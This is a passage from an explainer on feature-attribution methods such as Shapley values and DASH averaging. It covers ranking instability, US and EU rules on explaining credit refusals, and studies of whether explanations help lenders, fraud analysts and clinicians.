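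| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients, with the average input as baseline | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 0 |

The gradient gives a tie because the output rises equally fast with both features. Multiplying it by the input compares each feature with zero, which puts x₂ first. The last two methods compare each feature with its average, and x₂ equals its average, so it scores 0.

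In simulations with uncorrelated features, Koenen and Wright found that most methods other than plain gradients gave closely matching results for how a feature's effect varied from case to case, provided the data were centred on zero. The rankings still differed, because changing the baseline can shift all of a feature's scores up or down. Averaging over retrained models wouldn't remove this kind of difference.

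### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up the demand that a ranking order every pair. Their method, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), averages each feature's score over M independently trained models:

average score of feature j = (1/M) × Σ φⱼ(fᵢ)

Features whose averages are too close to separate count as tied.

The full DASH procedure starts with 200 boosted-tree models. Each tree can use only a random 10% to 50% of the features, so different models rely on different members of a correlated group. DASH discards the less accurate models, selects up to 30 that differ most in the features they use, and averages their Shapley values. On artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, Caraker and colleagues measured a stability of about 0.98, where 1 means every run gives the same ranking. Simply averaging over random seeds did equally well, and the usual single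 model reached 0.96. The gain was much larger on the breast cancer data, where stability rose from 0.38 for a single model to 0.86 with simple averaging and 0.93 with DASH.

Averaging alone can't produce a stable order for two features that are truly interchangeable. The gap between their averages shrinks as M grows, but either feature is still equally likely to rank higher. The ranking becomes stable only with a rule for declaring ties. Caraker and colleagues divide the average gap by its standard error and treat the order as unstable if the ratio is between −1.96 and 1.96.

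Separating features that differ slightly can take many models. To keep the risk of a wrong order at 5%, the paper gives the formula

M ≥ 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the true gap between the two scores and σ is how much the gap varies from model to model. For perimeter and area, this means about 120 models. The paper also reports that their order stopped flipping at M = 50, but those averages apparently came from a pool of just 50 models. If so, there was only one possible average of 50, and it had nothing to disagree with.

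The main objection to DASH is that an average over many models no longer explains the one that made the decision. Suppose half of the bank's retrained classifiers use only debt and half use only late payments. For a refused applicant, whichever feature a classifier uses lowers its output by 0.20, and the other has no effect. The average score is then −0.10 for each feature, which doesn't match the scores from any of the classifiers. If the bank's actual classifier uses only debt, correcting a mistake in the applicant's record of late payments won't change the output. Caraker and colleagues accept this limit. For debugging a particular model, they advise reporting that model's own scores with a warning that the order is unstable.

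Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, propose averaging the models' predictions and explaining the combined model instead. They focus mainly on importance measured by lost accuracy. Averaging separate scores reduces random variation but leaves each model's prediction errors in place, whereas a combined model usually predicts better. They report more accurate importance scores on standard benchmarks and on protein data from the UK Biobank, a large health study. Caraker and colleagues reply that explaining a single combined model doesn't fix the instability, and that a very large single model makes it worse. The second point doesn't count against the proposal, because the large model was one long sequence of boosted trees, not an average of independently trained models.

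Shapley values are additive, so for a single decision, the averaged model's scores equal the average of the separate models' scores, as long as left-out features are filled in the same way for every model. A bank could therefore have explanations that are both stable and faithful if it let the averaged model make its decisions. Debt and late payments would then each actually contribute −0.10. However, the bank would have to train and run many models instead of one.

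### Whether a reversal is an error

Defenders of single-model scores can reply that two models' opposite rankings can both be correct, since faithful scores should differ between models that rely on different features. Caraker and colleagues agree that a ranking from one model can be right about that model, but they object that it may change when the model is retrained. Krell and colleagues' results also suggest that much of the variation in scores reflects real differences in what the networks learned.

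A developer checking one network doesn't need the scores of other networks. Once the developer has chosen a method, a baseline and a way of filling in missing features, that network has one correct ranking, possibly with ties.

If retraining the model reverses the ranking of two genes, a scientist studying a disease can't rely on that ranking. Reporting a tie or a score for the pair is more honest.

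But a tie doesn't mean that both genes matter, because averaging can give credit to two strongly correlated genes even when only one affects the disease. More data can sometimes separate them, as it did for the sea temperatures. But if the two genes are always active together, more data of the same kind won't help, and the scientist needs an experiment that changes one gene without the other.

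## Do feature scores serve the people who use them?

A scientist who can't tell which of two correlated genes matters can wait for an experiment, but a US lender normally has 30 days to answer a completed application, and a doctor may have minutes to read an X-ray. Tests on real credit data show that the better tools find features that matter to a refusal, but applicants can rarely learn from these features how to get accepted. In experiments, explanations have often raised people's confidence more than their accuracy, although salience maps have helped with some visual tasks.

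### What US lenders must tell a refused applicant

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to the principal reasons for the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires those reasons to be specific, so lenders can't just say that the applicant's credit score was too low. According to *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide from the trade association America's Credit Unions, lenders can either send the reasons with the refusal or tell applicants that they have 60 days to ask for them.

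The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered. Lenders can't leave out a principal reason, but the commentary advises that listing more than four is unlikely to help. Lenders also don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

These rules matter to the dispute over filling-in because a lender that uses a scoring system must give reasons that relate only to factors the system scores. Conditional filling-in can give credit to a feature the model ignores, so a lender that copied those scores into a letter could break the rule. Marginal filling-in avoids this problem.

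The commentary lets lenders choose their method. They can compare the applicant with the average of all applicants, with the average of those who scored at or just above the pass mark, or use another method with similar results. The two comparisons are different baselines, so they can lead to different reasons. Suppose a scoring system takes off 1 point for every $1,000 of missing income and 2 points for every $1,000 of extra debt. An applicant with an income of $30,000 and debts of $20,000 would get these results:

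| Compared with | Average income | Average debt | Points lost on income | Points lost on debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | $60,000 | $15,000 | 30 | 10 |
| Applicants who just passed | $35,000 | $8,000 | 5 | 24 |

One letter would put income first and the other would put debt first, and both would follow a method that the commentary accepts.

In 2022, the CFPB issued a circular on how the rules apply to complex algorithms. In it, the bureau reminded lenders to validate the accuracy of any method that explains a model by approximating it. The bureau withdrew this circular in May 2025, along with one on its sample forms, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so it still applies. But lenders have lost some official guidance on checking their tools,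 and the bureau announced it was reducing its enforcement.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule issued in April, changed parts of the regulation, but its summary lists no change to the duty to give reasons. Under the new rule, the Act doesn't allow claims of disparate impact, which means harm to a protected group from a policy that looks neutral. Lenders had used feature scores to look for the causes of such disparities and now have less legal reason to do so. However, the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under the separate Fair Housing Act.

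### Tests on 3,000 refusals

Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested whether explanation tools can find the features behind a credit refusal. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, ran the study with researchers at Stanford. They used US credit-bureau records from 2009 to 2017 to train four models: a logistic regression, a small neural network, boosted trees and a neural network with hundreds of features. Five of the seven participating companies supplied reasons for refusals, and the researchers added four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME.

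Each tool named four features for each of 3,000 refused credit-card applicants, whose predicted risk of default was above 10%. The researchers then looked for another applicant with similar values on those features. If the features explain the refusal, the model should usually refuse this second applicant too. In a separate test, they changed the four features in the first applicant's favour and measured how far the predicted risk fell. The table shows average results for the complex models.

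| How the tool chose the features | Similar applicants the model accepted | Change in predicted risk | Refused applicants accepted after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest positive SHAP scores | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME scores | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 0 points | 2% |

The best tools all picked the features to which SHAP attributed the largest increases in risk. Two other SHAP tools ranked features by the size of their scores and ignored the sign, so they could pick a feature that had counted in the applicant's favour. These two did worse on the complex models.

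LIME's problem was also mainly with complex models. On the logistic regression, changing the features it identified lowered the risk by 12 points, compared with 7 points for the SHAP tools that used positive scores. Blattner and colleagues suggest that this is because LIME uses a linear approximation.

The comparison with similar applicants has a weakness when features are correlated. Someone who matches on one late-payment feature will probably match on the others, so a tool could pass the test by naming a feature that the model ignores. To check for this, the researchers also changed the feature most closely correlated with each named feature. Changing the named feature always lowered the risk more than changing the correlated one for the best SHAP tools, but in only 56% of comparisons for LIME.

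The choice of tool matters, since some tools in the study did no better than naming features at random. The study can't show that any tool found the four most important features, because nobody knows which features mattered most in real refusals.

### Why two tools can give different reasons

When two of the best SHAP tools explained the same refusal by the logistic regression, they shared an average of 2.4 of their four features. On the complex models, they shared 1.8. Two LIME tools shared 1.1 on the logistic regression and 0.3 on the complex models.

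Tools can disagree like this and both be right about the model. Suppose payments 30 days late and payments 60 days late each add 6 points to an applicant's risk, and the letter has room for one more reason. One tool might name the first and another the second. Applicants with one of these marks on their record often have the other, so a model that relied on just one could be about as accurate. Retraining can therefore change which of the two a model relies on, which is another way lenders can end up with conflicting reasons.

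Blattner and colleagues measured how closely the features named by different tools were correlated, on a scale from 0 to 100. For the complex models, the average was 45 for the best SHAP tools and 13 for LIME, compared with 17 for random pairs of features. Part of the disagreement between the SHAP tools therefore seems to be between features that carry similar information. But two tools that named the same feature would score 100, so if the average includes such cases, it overstates how similar the other pairs are.

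Lenders often group features into broader reasons before writing to applicants. To see whether this reduces disagreement, the researchers sorted the features into 14 types of information, such as credit limits or severe late payments, and separately into four types of loan. The table shows how many of the four reasons two tools had in common.

| Model and tools | Exact features | 14 types of information | 4 types of loan |
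|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, best SHAP tools | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Logistic regression, LIME | 1.1 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Complex models, best SHAP tools | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Complex models, LIME | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

The study concludes that most disagreements between the best tools on complex models disappear once features are grouped and correlations are accounted for. The table supports this only for the broadest grouping. Grouping features into 14 types of information removes about a fifth of the disagreement between the best SHAP tools, while grouping them into four types of loan removes more than half. With so few groups, tools can also easily agree by chance. Two tools that picked loan types at random would share about two of their four reasons if all the types were equally common. A letter that mentions only "credit cards" also gives the applicant little to check or correct.

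Grouping can also change which reason comes first. Suppose four features add the following amounts to an applicant's risk:

| Feature | Points added |
|---|---|
| Card balance | 10 |
| Short credit history | 9 |
| Payments 30 days late | 8 |
| Payments 60 days late | 7 |

A letter with room for two reasons would mention the card balance and the short history. If the lender first adds the scores of the two late-payment features, late payments contribute 15 points and become the main reason. When a model uses many versions of the same information, the letter can omit that information even if it is important, because no single version scores highly enough to be listed. Lenders should therefore combine the scores of related features before they choose the top reasons. The study didn't test this, because it grouped the features only after each tool had chosen its four features.

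### Why a reason is not a plan

A true reason may be something the applicant can't change, such as a default several years ago. Blattner and colleagues therefore also asked companies to suggest changes that would get each applicant accepted within a year. On average, the suggestions worked for 80% of applicants with the logistic regression, 36% with the boosted trees and 27% with the large neural network. The most successful tool for the neural network got 73% accepted, but it suggested an average of 538 changes per person. Many suggestions were also unrealistic. For the neural network, 43% of the changes were larger than any the researchers had seen over a year in their data.

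The suggested changes often had little to do with the reasons for the refusal. With three of the four models, a typical applicant's list of reasons and list of changes shared only one feature. About a third of applicants had lists with no features in common.

These results may make the task look harder than it is, since many of the applicants were far above the 10% limit. The test also treated features separately, although paying off a card can improve several at once. Treating them separately can also make the task look easier than it is, because someone who pays off a card with a personal loan may improve one feature and worsen another. Working out the effect of a real change takes causal knowledge that the credit records alone can't provide.

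### The right to an explanation in Europe

European law comes closer to requiring information about what would change a decision. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in this position "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of its result.

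The explanation must let the person understand which of their data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard. The CJEU suggested that a national court could accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. A company can find this out by changing the inputs and running the model again. Feature scores are a poor substitute, because income can have the same score in a model where a small raise helps the person and in one where it hurts them. If a company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

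Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk and applies when the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on the person.

It isn't clear whether a refused borrower can use this right yet. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 kept the Act's general starting date (*Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte) but postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes credit assessment among the postponed uses, and AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that Article 86 has no effect on credit decisions until then because it depends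 on the high-risk category, but the GDPR right doesn't depend on that date.

### Fraud analysts and eight kinds of Shapley value

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested whether Shapley values improve people's decisions. Most of the team work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. The 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from a real fraud system and four public datasets on subjects such as credit and maternal health.

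For each case, participants saw a model's risk score and decided whether the case was risky. In some reviews they saw only the score, and in others they also saw a bar chart of Shapley values and a list of reasons in words. The researchers kept the display the same while comparing eight versions of the Shapley value, which differed in how they filled in missing features. Participants also rated how confident they were and how clear the explanation was.

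The table gives odds ratios for five of the versions. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio above 1 means better odds than with no explanation, and for clarity it means better odds than with the average explanation.

| How missing features were filled in | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| With average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
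| Marginal, with each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |

None of the eight versions had a statistically significant effect on accuracy or reliably saved time. But confidence rose significantly with several of them, including conditional filling-in and average values. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see this as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

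The evidence for automation bias is incomplete. Greater confidence is harmless if people would have made the same decisions anyway, and the averages don't show whether explanations made participants accept more of the model's mistakes. The accuracy results are also too uncertain to rule out a moderate benefit. For the version with the highest accuracy, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is about 0.8 to 1.7. If participants were right 80% of the time without an explanation, they could be right anywhere from 76% to 87% of the time with one.

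The explanation that participants found clearest came from a method that drew a value for each missing feature separately. This method was not the most realistic, because it ignored every correlation in the data, including those among the missing features. People judge clarity from the chart, which doesn't show the artificial cases used to calculate the scores.

Standard tests of explanations were a poor guide to what people found clear. Filling in with zeros did best on a deletion test, but participants rated it the least clear of the eight methods. Many researchers assume that short explanations are easier to use, but explanations that concentrated credit on a few features were associated with lower confidence. Tests of faithfulness therefore can't replace trials with users.

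### Doctors and salience maps

Trials with doctors have produced mixed results. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from case notes and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when a heatmap came with the prediction.

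The researchers also tested deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. These models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them, but the difference was not statistically significant. The heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from bad advice, even though one of the main arguments for using them is that they expose this kind of fault.

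*Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024) compares the effects of correct and incorrect advice more directly. 220 physicians read chest X-rays with advice that the researchers presented as coming from an AI system. The explanations either marked the relevant area on the X-ray or compared the image with examples from earlier cases. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with the marked area and 85.3% with the examples. When it was wrong, they were right 23.6% of the time with the marked area and 26.1% with the examples.

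On these figures, marking the area would give better average results than showing examples if the AI is right more than a quarter of the time. But neither kind of explanation helped most physicians notice wrong advice. A trial's average accuracy alone can hide this, particularly if the AI is usually right.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner et al., 2024) reports the clearest positive result. The study compared how well people performed with AI predictions alone and with added heatmaps. Factory workers made 9,600 judgements about whether electronic products had defects, and radiologists made 5,650 judgements about whether chest X-rays showed lung lesions. Heatmaps improved performance by 7.7 percentage points among factory workers and 4.7 points among radiologists.

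Heatmaps may have helped more here because a defect or a lesion is in a particular place, so a user can look at the highlighted spot and judge whether anything is there. By contrast, a clinician who sees a highlighted area on an 85-year-old's X-ray can't tell from the map that the model based its diagnosis on the patient's age.
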